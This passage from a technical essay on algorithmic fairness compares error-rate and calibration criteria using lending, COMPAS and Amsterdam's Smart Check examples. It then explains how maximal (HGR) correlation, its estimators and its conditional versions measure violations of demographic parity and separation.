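| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The algorithm violates separation because room B contains more uncertain cases. The incompatibility results don't explain this violation, because the base rates are equal.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains why one threshold might be fair anyway. A decision maker who knows someone's probability p of being a positive case should act when the expected value of acting is higher than that of not acting. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the values of the four possible results, this happens when

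p > (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

If a lender gains €1 on a loan that is repaid, loses €3 on one that isn't, and neither gains nor loses by refusing, it should lend only to applicants whose probability of repayment is at least 3/4. This threshold should be the same for every group unless the costs of error differ between groups. To equalise error rates, the lender would usually have to set different thresholds, and so refuse some people who are more likely to repay than others it approves.

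With a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate commonly has the higher false positive rate, but it doesn't have to, contrary to what Long says. Suppose 60% of one group are certain to be positive and the rest are certain to be negative, while half of another group have a 60% chance of being positive and half have a 20% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is zero in the first group, whose base rate is 60%, and 33% in the second, whose base rate is 40%.

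A defender of separation can answer that the distribution of risk depends on what the decision maker chooses to measure. Nobody could learn more about Hedden's coins, but the income lender could measure more than income. Repayers in group b look risky to it because it checks only something that most of them lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two arguments of this kind. Grant calls it "evidentiary unfairness" when disadvantaged people who would repay can't show that they would, because they have fewer of the features that predict repayment. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

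Long accepts part of this. On Long's view, people can complain if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, and a calibrated score isn't enough to make a procedure fair. This suggests collecting better data, where it exists, before adopting separate thresholds.

### Do unequal error rates make a decision unfair?

Hedden concludes from the coins that calibration is the only one of eleven proposed statistical criteria that could be necessary for fairness. One case is enough for this argument if the algorithm in it is perfectly fair. Hedden acknowledges that races and sexes, unlike rooms, have histories of oppression and affect people's features and behaviour. Critics such as Lazar and Stone think that, because of those facts, unequal error rates can matter for real groups even if they don't for rooms.

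Long argues more directly that unequal false positive rates don't give anyone grounds to complain of unfairness. In one example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has 10 and 20. In both sections, 80% of the B grades are correct. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Long thinks a wronged student in section 2 can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section.

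The example is less clear than Long suggests. The A grades are correct 90% of the time in section 1 but only 60% in section 2, so the teacher's grades don't satisfy sufficiency either. If the teacher ignores sections and all A papers look alike, the error rates should be about equal. If they stay at 10% and 40%, either the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers or the teacher reads them differently, in which case the student is right.

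Hellman gives error rates a larger role by separating belief from action. A juror who is 75% confident that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because wrongly convicting someone is much worse than wrongly holding them liable. Equal predictive value is relevant to how confident people should be, but Hellman thinks fairness usually concerns what they do, which also depends on how bad each kind of error is.

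Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. For COMPAS, ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. At first sight, the tool appears to give less weight to wrongly detaining a black defendant than to wrongly detaining a white one. Separation guarantees equal ratios, but the ratios can also be equal when separation fails. For example, if both error rates are 20% in one group and 40% in the other, the ratio is 1 in each group.

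Hellman then concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio depends on the strength of the evidence against the people in each group. It can therefore differ even if the decision maker weighs errors the same way for each group. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to check the data for bias and to hesitate before using data that may compound an injustice, not as unfair in themselves.

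Hellman and Hedden therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be prima facie evidence of unfairness. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends this view to all the statistical criteria, arguing that each has counterexamples as both a necessary and a sufficient condition for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen challenges calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) instead defends a causal principle for distributing the risk of error.

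The evidential view fits the examples best. A gap in error rates can come from bad data, careless measurement of one group or harmless differences in risk, and the gap alone doesn't show which. What the decision does to people also matters. Long imagines using COMPAS to pay a cash benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the benefit.

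### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The original lender in the loan example knows that 480 of the 560 people it approved in group a repaid, and 240 of the 380 in group b. It can calculate the repayment rate among approved people, but not the true positive rate, because it doesn't know how many of the 440 people it refused in group a and the 620 in group b would have repaid. Its records are consistent with any true positive rate from 52% to 100% in group a and from 28% to 100% in group b, so it can't tell from them whether separation holds or fails badly.

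The lender could estimate the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though it would have more defaults. A court can't easily release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous. Detention also changes the outcome, as Long notes, since a detained defendant has little chance to reoffend. Demographic parity avoids these problems because an auditor can calculate approval rates without knowing any outcomes.

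### What laws and audits measure

Legal tests more often concern selection rates or inputs than error rates. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment is a loose test of demographic parity that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The original lender satisfies separation but would fail this test, because its approval rate for group b is 68% of its rate for group a. The quota lender would pass, even though it refuses 150 people who would repay. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that the rule does not legally establish discrimination and often flags the wrong practices. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the auditors also compare selection rates, or the rates at which groups score above the median.

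Since December 2012, European Union law has barred insurers from using gender as an input when they set premiums. Removing an attribute in this way guarantees neither demographic parity nor separation.

Separation can create a legal difficulty, because a decision maker often needs to use the protected attribute to equalise error rates. Hellman argues that US constitutional law allows more room for this than many designers assume. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, and an algorithm that knows race could use it only for white defendants. She argues that such uses don't always count as unequal treatment by race, and that greater accuracy would reduce the disparity in errors.

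### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam had to choose among these measures when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using results that the city supplied. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, none of them explicitly gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The original model gave these results:

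| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants when measured by selection rates and false positive rates, but Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

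The city's measure is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation, so it differs from both demographic parity and separation. That share, inferred from the figures, was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Equalizing the measure would therefore make non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants who needed none. The measure also doesn't count missed cases. The model flagged about 59% of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation and 44% of the Dutch ones, which also violates separation.

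The city reweighted the training cases and retrained the model. Among applications that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applications that didn't. This nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

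The improvement did not last when the city piloted the model on new applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem. The city abandoned the project that November. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but still describes it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city made that judgement before the pilot.

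A more accurate model can reduce several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another when base rates differ. Smart Check's labels made such an improvement hard to achieve or verify. They came from past investigations, in which caseworkers may have judged some groups more harshly, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Separation measured on these labels would have shown whether the model agreed equally well with investigators about each group, but not whether it treated honest applicants alike.

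Even with good labels, the model's error rates would have described only the first step. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. In Amsterdam, an applicant's chance of wrongly losing benefits depended on all three employees and the model.

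## How does maximal correlation measure violations of demographic parity?

Pearson correlation can be zero even when a prediction depends entirely on the protected attribute, just as it is zero for a normal variable and its cosine. Suppose an insurer rescales drivers' ages to a number A that runs from −1 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest, with drivers spread evenly over the range, and sets premiums in proportion to A². The youngest and oldest drivers pay the most, and middle-aged drivers pay the least. Age determines the premium exactly, so demographic parity fails badly, but the covariance of A and A² is E[A³] − E[A]·E[A²] = 0 because the positive and negative halves of the range cancel. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki use A and A² as their example in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*.

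An auditor who thought of squaring A first would find a correlation of 1. The HGR maximal correlation removes the need to guess the right transformation by searching over all of them:

HGR(Ŷ,A) = sup E[f(Ŷ)·g(A)], where E[f(Ŷ)] = E[g(A)] = 0 and Var[f(Ŷ)] = Var[g(A)] = 1.

Here "sup", the supremum, can be read as "maximum", and f and g can be any functions that meet the conditions. Since both have mean 0 and variance 1, the average of their product is their correlation.

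Hirschfeld proposed maximal correlation in 1935, and Gebelein (1941) and Rényi (1959) developed it. Probability theorists also call it the ρ-mixing coefficient or the Hilbertian correlation (Peyre, 2010, *Tensorizing maximal correlations*). Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) brought it into fairness research in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* to protect attributes such as age or financial status without dividing them into bands. Giuliani explains in the doctoral thesis *Detection and Enforcement of Non Linear Correlations* that moving the boundaries of such bands can change the measured unfairness unpredictably, which also leaves room for manipulation.

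### What the number means

HGR lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two variables are independent, so HGR(Ŷ,A) = 0 is equivalent to demographic parity. Let f indicate whether the prediction falls in some set S, and g whether the attribute falls in some set T, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. If HGR is 0, f and g are uncorrelated, so P(Ŷ in S, A in T) = P(Ŷ in S)·P(A in T). This holds for every S and T, so the variables are independent.

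At the other extreme, HGR is 1 if some function of the prediction always equals some function of the attribute. Neither variable has to determine the other, as an example in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) shows. Let A be normally distributed with mean 0, and let Ŷ = arctan(A²) + πC, where C is a coin toss with value 0 or 1. Then tan(Ŷ) = A², so HGR is 1. But the sign of A is independent of Ŷ, so the best guess of A from Ŷ under squared error is always 0. An auditor who tested for dependence by training a model to make that guess would find none.

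If Ŷ and A are jointly normal with correlation r, HGR equals |r|, so transforming Ŷ and A cannot produce a correlation above |r|. *Network Maximal Correlation* (2016) traces this result to Lancaster.

HGR has no sign, so it doesn't show which group a model favours. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) similarly objects that HGR measures overall dependence without identifying the people affected. The functions that achieve the maximum contain some of the information missing from this value. For the insurer above, g is a rescaled A², which puts the youngest and oldest drivers at one end and the middle-aged at the other.

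### The second singular value

For variables with finitely many values, linear algebra replaces the search over functions. Witsenhausen's theorem (1975) starts from the joint table of probabilities and divides each cell by the square root of the product of its marginals:

Q(ŷ,a) = P(ŷ,a) / √(P(ŷ)·P(a)).

HGR is the second largest singular value of this matrix. Kinjo and Ohkubo (2026) prove this in full in *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, and the proof is short enough to outline here.

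We want to maximise Σ f(ŷ)·P(ŷ,a)·g(a). Set u(ŷ) = √P(ŷ)·f(ŷ) and v(a) = √P(a)·g(a). The sum becomes uᵀQv, and the two variance conditions require u and v to have length 1. Over all such vectors, the maximum of uᵀQv is the largest singular value of Q, which is always 1 and is achieved by the constant functions f = g = 1. The conditions on the means exclude these constants, because f has mean 0 exactly when u is perpendicular to the vector of values √P(ŷ), and similarly for g. The maximum over the remaining directions is the second singular value.

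For the original lender in the loan example, 28% of all applicants are approved members of group a and 19% are approved members of group b. The matrix Q is:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.28/√(0.47 × 0.5) = 0.5776 | 0.19/√(0.47 × 0.5) = 0.3919 |
| Refused | 0.22/√(0.53 × 0.5) = 0.4274 | 0.31/√(0.53 × 0.5) = 0.6022 |

The product of a two-by-two matrix's singular values is the absolute value of its determinant, which here is 0.5776 × 0.6022 − 0.3919 × 0.4274 = 0.180. The first singular value is 1, so the second, which is HGR, is 0.180.

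There is a shortcut for this case. Any function of a yes-or-no variable just stretches or shifts its 0-1 coding, which leaves the size of the correlation unchanged. HGR is therefore the absolute value of the ordinary correlation between the two codings, known as the phi coefficient:

HGR = |approval gap| × √( P(a)·P(b) / (P(approved)·P(refused)) ).

The 18-point gap again gives a maximal correlation of 0.18 × 0.5/0.499 = 0.180. It is 0.612 for the income lender, which approves 70% of one group and 10% of the other, and 0 for the quota lender.

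HGR is close to the approval gap here only because the groups are the same size and the lender approves about half of all applicants. If group b made up 5% of applicants and the approval rates stayed at 56% and 38%, HGR would fall to 0.079. HGR can therefore be low even when the gap is large, if one group is small. Grari and colleagues describe HGR as invariant to changes in the marginal distributions, which is true for relabeling a variable's values or stretching its scale, but not for changing the group sizes.

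### The chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence, one of the f-divergences that Benger and Ligett use, limits HGR from above. For a joint table it is

χ² = Σ (P(ŷ,a) − P(ŷ)P(a))² / (P(ŷ)P(a)) = Σ Q(ŷ,a)² − 1.

The sum of the squared entries of any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on are the singular values of Q, then σ₁ = 1 cancels the −1 and leaves

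χ² = σ₂² + σ₃² + … ≥ σ₂² = HGR².

*On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (2015) uses this identity. If either variable has only two values, there is no σ₃, so the bound is exact. For the original lender, χ² is 0.0325, the square of 0.180. Multiplying χ² by the number of applicants, 2,000, gives 65, the statistic in the chi-squared test of independence.

With more values, the bound can be loose. *Maximal Correlation Secrecy* (2014) shows that HGR² is at least χ²/(k − 1), where k is the smaller number of values. If a prediction reveals exactly which of ten age bands a person belongs to, every singular value is 1, so HGR² is 1 and χ² is 9, which meets this lower bound exactly. For jointly normal variables, the singular values are |r|, r², |r|³ and so on, and their squares add up to χ² = r²/(1 − r²). At r = 0.5, HGR² is 0.25 and χ² is 0.33, but at r = 0.9 they are 0.81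 and 4.26.

The gap arises because χ² adds up every form of dependence, while HGR measures only the strongest. Suppose ten unrelated applicants apply to the original lender, with their ten decisions treated as one variable and their ten groups as another. By a classical result that Peyre extends, HGR for the whole set is the maximum over the separate pairs, so it stays at 0.180, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 0.0325 to 0.377. Both measures are zero only under independence, so an analyst can use either to test for demographic parity, but they can rank two imperfect models differently.

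### Why an estimate needs restricted functions

When the distribution is known, HGR can be computed even if the distribution is very large. Kinjo and Ohkubo recovered the best transformations for synthetic distributions with 10¹⁵ configurations, stored in compressed form. Auditors, however, have only a sample of people, and the definition doesn't work when applied directly to a sample.

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 applicants whose ages, measured to the minute, are all different. If g maps each age to the score of the one applicant who has it, and the scores are left as they are, the two lists of numbers are identical. Their correlation is therefore 1, even if the model assigned the scores at random. In Witsenhausen's terms, if the scores are all different too, the sample table has a single nonzero entry in each row and column, and all its singular values are 1. Giuliani, Misino and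 Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, point out that this can happen whenever the protected attribute takes many values.

Grouping the values into bands reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an auditor sorts 500 people into ten age bands and ten score bands, and age and score are independent, chance alone gives a χ² of about 81/500 = 0.16. The sample HGR must then be between about 0.13 and 0.40, although the true value is 0. With two groups, two decisions and 2,000 applicants, chance typically gives a sample HGR of only about 0.02, so the original lender's 0.180 is clearly more than noise.

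Every practical estimator therefore limits the functions it can use. It misses real dependence if the limits are too tight, and it picks up dependence that exists only in the sample if they are too loose.

### Four ways to estimate it

The oldest approach, Breiman and Friedman's alternating conditional expectations (1985), improves one function at a time. For a fixed g, the best f(ŷ) is the average of g(A) among people with prediction ŷ, rescaled to variance 1. The algorithm then fixes f, improves g in the same way, and repeats. With continuous data, it estimates those averages from people with similar values. The fairness methods below also produce gradients, which a training algorithm can use to change the model and reduce the measured dependence.

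Mary and colleagues first estimate the joint distribution by placing a small bell curve on each observed pair of prediction and attribute and evaluating the sum of the curves on a grid. They treat the grid as a probability table. Summing its rows and columns gives the marginals, and dividing each entry by the square root of the product of its marginals gives Q. The sum of the squared entries of Q, minus 1, is χ². Using χ² as a penalty pushes down HGR because χ² bounds HGR from above. The method works on mini-batches, the small random subsets of data used to train neural networks.

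Placing a bell curve on each point is equivalent to adding independent noise to both variables, which tends to weaken the dependence between them. If the curves are 0.3 standard deviations wide, two normal variables with a correlation of 1 appear to have a correlation of 0.92. The estimate of χ² is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the true HGR².

In *Rényi Fair Inference*, Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019) avoid density estimation by considering only discrete attributes, such as sex or race. They average the classifier's predicted probabilities within each group to fill in the joint table, form Q, and compute its second singular vector. They then update the model by one step towards lower error and lower HGR², and recompute the table. They prove that this procedure converges to an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the model bring almost no further improvement.

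When the attribute has only two values, a regression can replace the singular vector. The analyst predicts the group from the decision, and HGR² is the share of the variance in group membership that the regression explains. In the loan example, 59.6% of approved applicants and 41.5% of refused applicants belong to group a. Knowing the decision reduces the variance of group membership by 3.25%, from 0.25 to 0.2419, so HGR is the square root of 0.0325, or 0.180.

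**Paired neural networks.** Grari and colleagues let one neural network play the part of f and another the part of g. At each step they

1. draw a batch of people and feed the prediction to the first network and the attribute to the second;
2. subtract each network's average output over the batch and divide by its standard deviation;
3. multiply the two standardised outputs for each person and average the products;
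4. adjust both networks to increase this average.

The average after many steps is the estimate of HGR. The networks can represent only some functions, so the estimate can't exceed the highest value obtainable on the training data. That value can be far above the true HGR, as the example of the 1,000 applicants shows. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true HGR as the sample grows, given a suitable choice of networks, but their theorem doesn't give a sufficient sample size.

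*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) restricts f and g to polynomials, so g(a) is a weighted sum of a, a², a³ and so on up to a chosen degree. Finding the best weights is then a least-squares problem with one constraint, which a standard solver handles without randomness. If both polynomials have degree 1, the estimate is the absolute value of ordinary correlation, which is 0 for the insurer's premiums. Allowing g to have degree 2 raises the estimate to 1.

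Raising the degrees can only increase the estimate. On three benchmark datasets it barely rose beyond about degree 3, but Giuliani's thesis recommends degree 5 for training, because a model penalised only for the dependence an estimator can detect may learn to keep the same dependence in a form the estimator can't detect. An insurer that trained its prices to have zero ordinary correlation with age could still charge premiums proportional to A².

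Giuliani and Lombardi also offer a faster version, called HGR-SK, in which only one of the two functions can be a curve. It tries the curve on each variable in turn and keeps the higher result.

### How the estimators compare

Published comparisons favor different estimation methods. Grari and colleagues generated four datasets of 500 pairs, each with a strong non-linear relationship, and varied the amount of noise. They compared their networks with the density grid and with the randomized dependence coefficient, which applies random sine waves to the variables and looks for the most correlated combination. Without noise, the true HGR was 1 for all four datasets. The networks recovered this value each time, while the other two methods gave lower estimates for the two most irregular relationships. With noise, the networks always gave the highest estimate, which Grari and colleagues took to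 be the most accurate.

Giuliani and Lombardi found that the networks can overestimate the correlation, so the highest estimate isn't always the best. They tested known relationships with ten samples of noise and ten runs per method. The density grid's estimates were often too low. The networks' estimates were too high when the points lay around a circle, and they varied from run to run. The degree-5 polynomials stayed close to the reference value except for y = sin(x²), a curve too wavy for them to fit. HGR-SK was the fastest method but failed on the circle, where both functions need to be nonlinear.

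*Detection and Enforcement of Non Linear Correlations* extends the comparison to eleven relationships and sixteen noise levels, in 123,200 runs. The density grid gave low values even without noise, and the networks' estimates sometimes exceeded the reference value. The random sine waves did about as well as the polynomials and ran 10 to 100 times faster, but their results were more erratic.

The reference value in these tests is the correlation under the functions used to generate the data. When there is noise, other functions may give a higher correlation, so a result above the reference doesn't prove an error. Giuliani and Lombardi found stronger evidence of error on the circle, where the correlation dropped sharply when they applied the networks' learned functions to new points from the same distribution.

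They also used three of the estimators to train models under a limit on HGR between the prediction and a continuous attribute. On the US Census data, the model predicted child poverty and the attribute was income. On Communities & Crime, it predicted violent crime and the attribute was the percentage of white residents. On Adult, it predicted income and the attribute was age. The accuracy and HGR values below come from held-out data. Accuracy is R², the share of variance explained, for the first two datasets. For Adult, it is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

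| Dataset and limit | Estimator | Accuracy | HGR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.4 | No limit | 0.69 | – | 32 s |
| | Polynomials | 0.20 | 0.36 | 70 s |
| | HGR-SK | 0.22 | 0.36 | 38 s |
| | Networks | 0.19 | 0.35 | 88 s |
| Communities, 0.3 | No limit | 0.52 | – | 6 s |
| | Polynomials | 0.27 | 0.37 | 39 s |
| | HGR-SK | 0.27 | 0.36 | 12 s |
| | Networks | 0.28 | 0.46 | 60 s |
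| Adult, 0.2 | No limit | 0.91 | – | 15 s |
| | Polynomials | 0.88 | 0.19 | 57 s |
| | HGR-SK | 0.87 | 0.20 | 22 s |
| | Networks | 0.88 | 0.20 | 73 s |

Giuliani and Lombardi say that the networks often lose slightly more accuracy, but the differences are within the variation between runs. The clearest difference is in speed. On Communities, every method met the limit in training but exceeded it on held-out data, and the networks exceeded it by the most. Each method measured HGR with its own estimator, so a method whose estimator underestimates HGR would look better in this table than it is.

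The choice of measure can determine which method appears to perform better. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) compares the chi-squared penalty of Mary and colleagues with one based on Soft-HGR, a relaxed form of HGR. In one experiment, Soft-HGR did no better when the researchers measured the remaining dependence with an HGR estimate, but modestly better when they used mutual information. In another experiment, it did better on both measures.

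*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* argues against using such estimates to rank models, because neither the bounds nor the networks guarantee their accuracy. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) still calls accurate estimation of HGR for continuous attributes an unsolved problem. An auditor can reduce the risk by measuring dependence with a different estimator from the one used in training, on data not used to fit the model or the estimator's functions.

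### Is HGR the right quantity to measure?

Besides the problem with finite samples, Giuliani and colleagues raise two objections that would remain even if auditors knew HGR exactly.

First, HGR measures any kind of dependence, including kinds that may not matter. If premiums average €300 at every age but vary more among older drivers, HGR is above 0. Giuliani and colleagues argue that an innocent third factor might explain the wider spread, and that discrimination sometimes concerns only the average.

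Second, HGR doesn't measure the size of the differences. If an insurer moves every premium halfway towards the overall average, the differences between ages shrink by half, but HGR stays the same because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

They propose an alternative, generalized disparate impact (GeDI), which measures how strongly the average prediction varies with the attribute. The analyst chooses some functions of A, such as A and A², and fits the prediction to them by least squares. GeDI is the sum of the absolute values of the fitted coefficients. With A alone, it is the slope of a straight line:

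GeDI = |Cov(A,Ŷ) / Var(A)|.

For two groups coded 0 and 1, this slope is the difference between their average predictions, so the original lender's GeDI equals its approval gap of 0.18. It would still be 0.18 if group b made up only 5% of applicants. GeDI is quick to compute and involves no randomness. An analyst can also use it to forbid some forms of dependence on age while permitting others.

GeDI has these advantages because it is less strict than demographic parity. It is 0 for the premiums whose spread widens with age, which also satisfy the "weak" notion of demographic parity because that notion compares only averages. A third factor such as mileage may justify the wider spread, and comparing drivers with the same mileage would test that explanation directly, but GeDI ignores the spread whatever its cause. Because GeDI is sensitive to scale, it also depends on units, so quoting premiums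 in cents instead of euros multiplies it by 100. Its value can also depend on which functions the analyst includes. For premiums equal to A², GeDI is 0 if the analyst includes only A, and 1 if the analyst adds A².

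## How is maximal correlation conditioned on the true label?

The original lender satisfies separation, but its HGR across all applicants is 0.180 because base rates differ, which separation permits. To measure violations of separation, an analyst calculates HGR separately among people with the same true label and then combines the results.

### HGR within one stratum

For the people whose true label is y, define

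HGR_y = sup E[f(Ŷ)·g(A) | Y=y],

where f and g have mean 0 and variance 1 among those people. This is ordinary HGR, calculated from the table P(ŷ,a|y) instead of P(ŷ,a), so it is 0 exactly when Ŷ and A are independent within the stratum.

If everyone in the stratum gets the same prediction, no function of Ŷ has variance 1. *On Conditional Correlations* (Yu, 2018) covers such cases by setting a correlation to 0 when either variance is 0. Fairness measures need this rule because a perfect predictor is constant in every stratum and should score 0.

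For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the shortcut from the previous section becomes

HGR_y = |approval gap| × √( P(a|y)·P(b|y) / (P(approved|y)·P(refused|y)) ),

where the gap is now between people with the same label. Suppose the lender in the loan example starts approving only 60% of group b's repayers, which is 180 of the 300, and changes nothing else. Two thirds of all repayers are in group a, and the lender approves 660 of the 900 repayers, or 73.3%. The gap is 20 points, so HGR among repayers is 0.2 × √(0.2222/0.1956) = 0.213. Among defaulters, the lender still approves 20% of each group, so HGR is 0.

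### Combining the strata

To get a single number, let the two functions depend on the label as well, as f(Ŷ,Y) and g(A,Y), and require both to have mean 0 given Y. The result then depends on how we fix their variances. If each function has variance 1 over the whole population,

sup E[f·g] = max HGR_y,

the largest stratum value. If each function has variance 1 within every stratum,

sup E[f·g] = Σ P(y)·HGR_y,

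the average of the stratum values weighted by the size of each stratum.

To prove both, let s_y and t_y be the standard deviations of f and g in stratum y. Their correlation there is at most HGR_y, so

E[f·g] ≤ Σ P(y)·s_y·t_y·HGR_y.

If every s_y and t_y is 1, the right-hand side is the weighted mean, and the best pair of functions in each stratum achieves it. If only the overall variances are 1, then Σ P(y)·s_y·t_y is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the right-hand side can't exceed the largest HGR_y. Functions that are zero outside the stratum with the largest HGR_y can achieve this bound. In the altered loan example, f and g are zero for defaulters, and for repayers they are the usual standardised functions multiplied by 1/√0.45, or about 1.49.

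The same inequality gives other weightings. If f and g have variance w_y/P(y) in stratum y, the result is Σ w_y·HGR_y. Equal weights give the mean of the stratum values, which Grari and colleagues use when the label is a number of insurance claims.

All these versions are zero exactly when separation holds. Each HGR_y is nonnegative, so the maximum, or a mean with positive weights, is zero only if every HGR_y is zero, meaning that Ŷ and A are independent in every stratum. Yu, Li and Chen (2016) prove this for the maximum in *Generalized Common Informations*, using indicator functions within each stratum as in the earlier proof for unconditional HGR.

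If Y is constant, there is only one stratum, which contains everybody. Every version then equals HGR(Ŷ,A), the measure of violations of demographic parity.

| | Original lender | Altered lender | Income lender | Quota lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGR, all applicants | 0.180 | 0.242 | 0.612 | 0 |
| HGR, repayers | 0 | 0.213 | 0.625 | 0.316 |
| HGR, defaulters | 0 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.300 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0.213 | 0.625 | 0.316 |
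| Plain mean | 0 | 0.107 | 0.563 | 0.308 |
| Weighted mean | 0 | 0.096 | 0.557 | 0.308 |

Conditioning on the true label changes how the lenders rank. The quota lender has the lowest HGR over all applicants, but it violates separation more than the altered lender under every version of the conditional measure. The choice of version matters most for the altered lender, whose violation is confined to one stratum.

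### Maximum or mean?

Both versions predate their use in fairness research. Yu credits the first definition of conditional maximal correlation to Ardestanizadeh and colleagues (2010), whose *Linear Sum Capacity for Gaussian Multiple Access Channels with Feedback* studies how much information several senders can transmit over a shared noisy channel. Their definition fixes the variances given Y, which leads to the weighted mean.

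Beigi and Gohari (2014), in *Monotone Measures for Non-Local Correlations*, used the maximum to study measurements on two parts of a physical system. Two experimenters each choose a setting and observe an outcome, and the measure is the largest HGR between the outcomes over all pairs of settings. The experimenters choose the settings freely, so they have no fixed distribution to weight an average. Yu and colleagues then showed that fixing only the overall variances gives the same maximum. They used this maximum to study how much information a third variable must contain to bring the remaining correlation between two others below a chosen level.

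In fairness problems the true label does have a distribution, so an analyst has to decide whether to use it. The maximum ignores how common each label is. Suppose the original lender's data also contain two applicants with a third label, "repaid late", one from each group, and the lender approves only one of them. HGR in this stratum is 1, because the decision identifies the group. These two people out of 2,002 raise the maximum from 0 to 1, but they raise the plain mean only to 0.333 and the weighted mean only to 0.001. Yu states the general result that the maximum can be discontinuous where a label has probability zero, because a label counts in full once it has any positive probability, however small.

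The weighted mean, by contrast, gives little weight to dependence in a rare stratum. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent and HGR among them is 0.5, they add only 0.005 to the mean, even though a bank may care most about how its system treats the customers involved. Reporting HGR for each stratum avoids this problem when the label has only a few values.

With a continuous label, the weighted mean becomes an integral and the maximum becomes an essential supremum, which ignores any set of label values whose total probability is zero. With an ordinary supremum, altering the distribution at a single claims cost, such as €1,234.56, could change the measure even though the probability that a driver has exactly that cost is zero.

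The chi-squared divergence gives another summary of conditional HGR. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, note that it bounds squared HGR within each stratum, as it does for the whole population. For the altered lender, the divergence equals squared HGR, at 0.0455 among repayers and 0 among defaulters. The weighted mean is 0.0205, and its square root is 0.143. Four reasonable summaries of the same lender therefore give 0.213, 0.143, 0.107 and 0.096. So two published values of "conditional HGR" are comparable only if the researchers combined the strata in the same way.

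### Errors in published definitions

The functions f and g must have mean 0 within each stratum. Ardestanizadeh and colleagues call this condition crucial, because without it both functions could depend on Y alone and the measure would always be 1. Sohn and colleagues' printed definition has this flaw, because it lets f and g depend on Y but requires mean 0 and variance 1 only over the whole population. In the loan example, f and g can then both equal the standardised label, which is 1.106 for every repayer and −0.905 for every defaulter. The average of their product is 1, so the measure equals 1 for every lender, including the original one, which satisfies separation.

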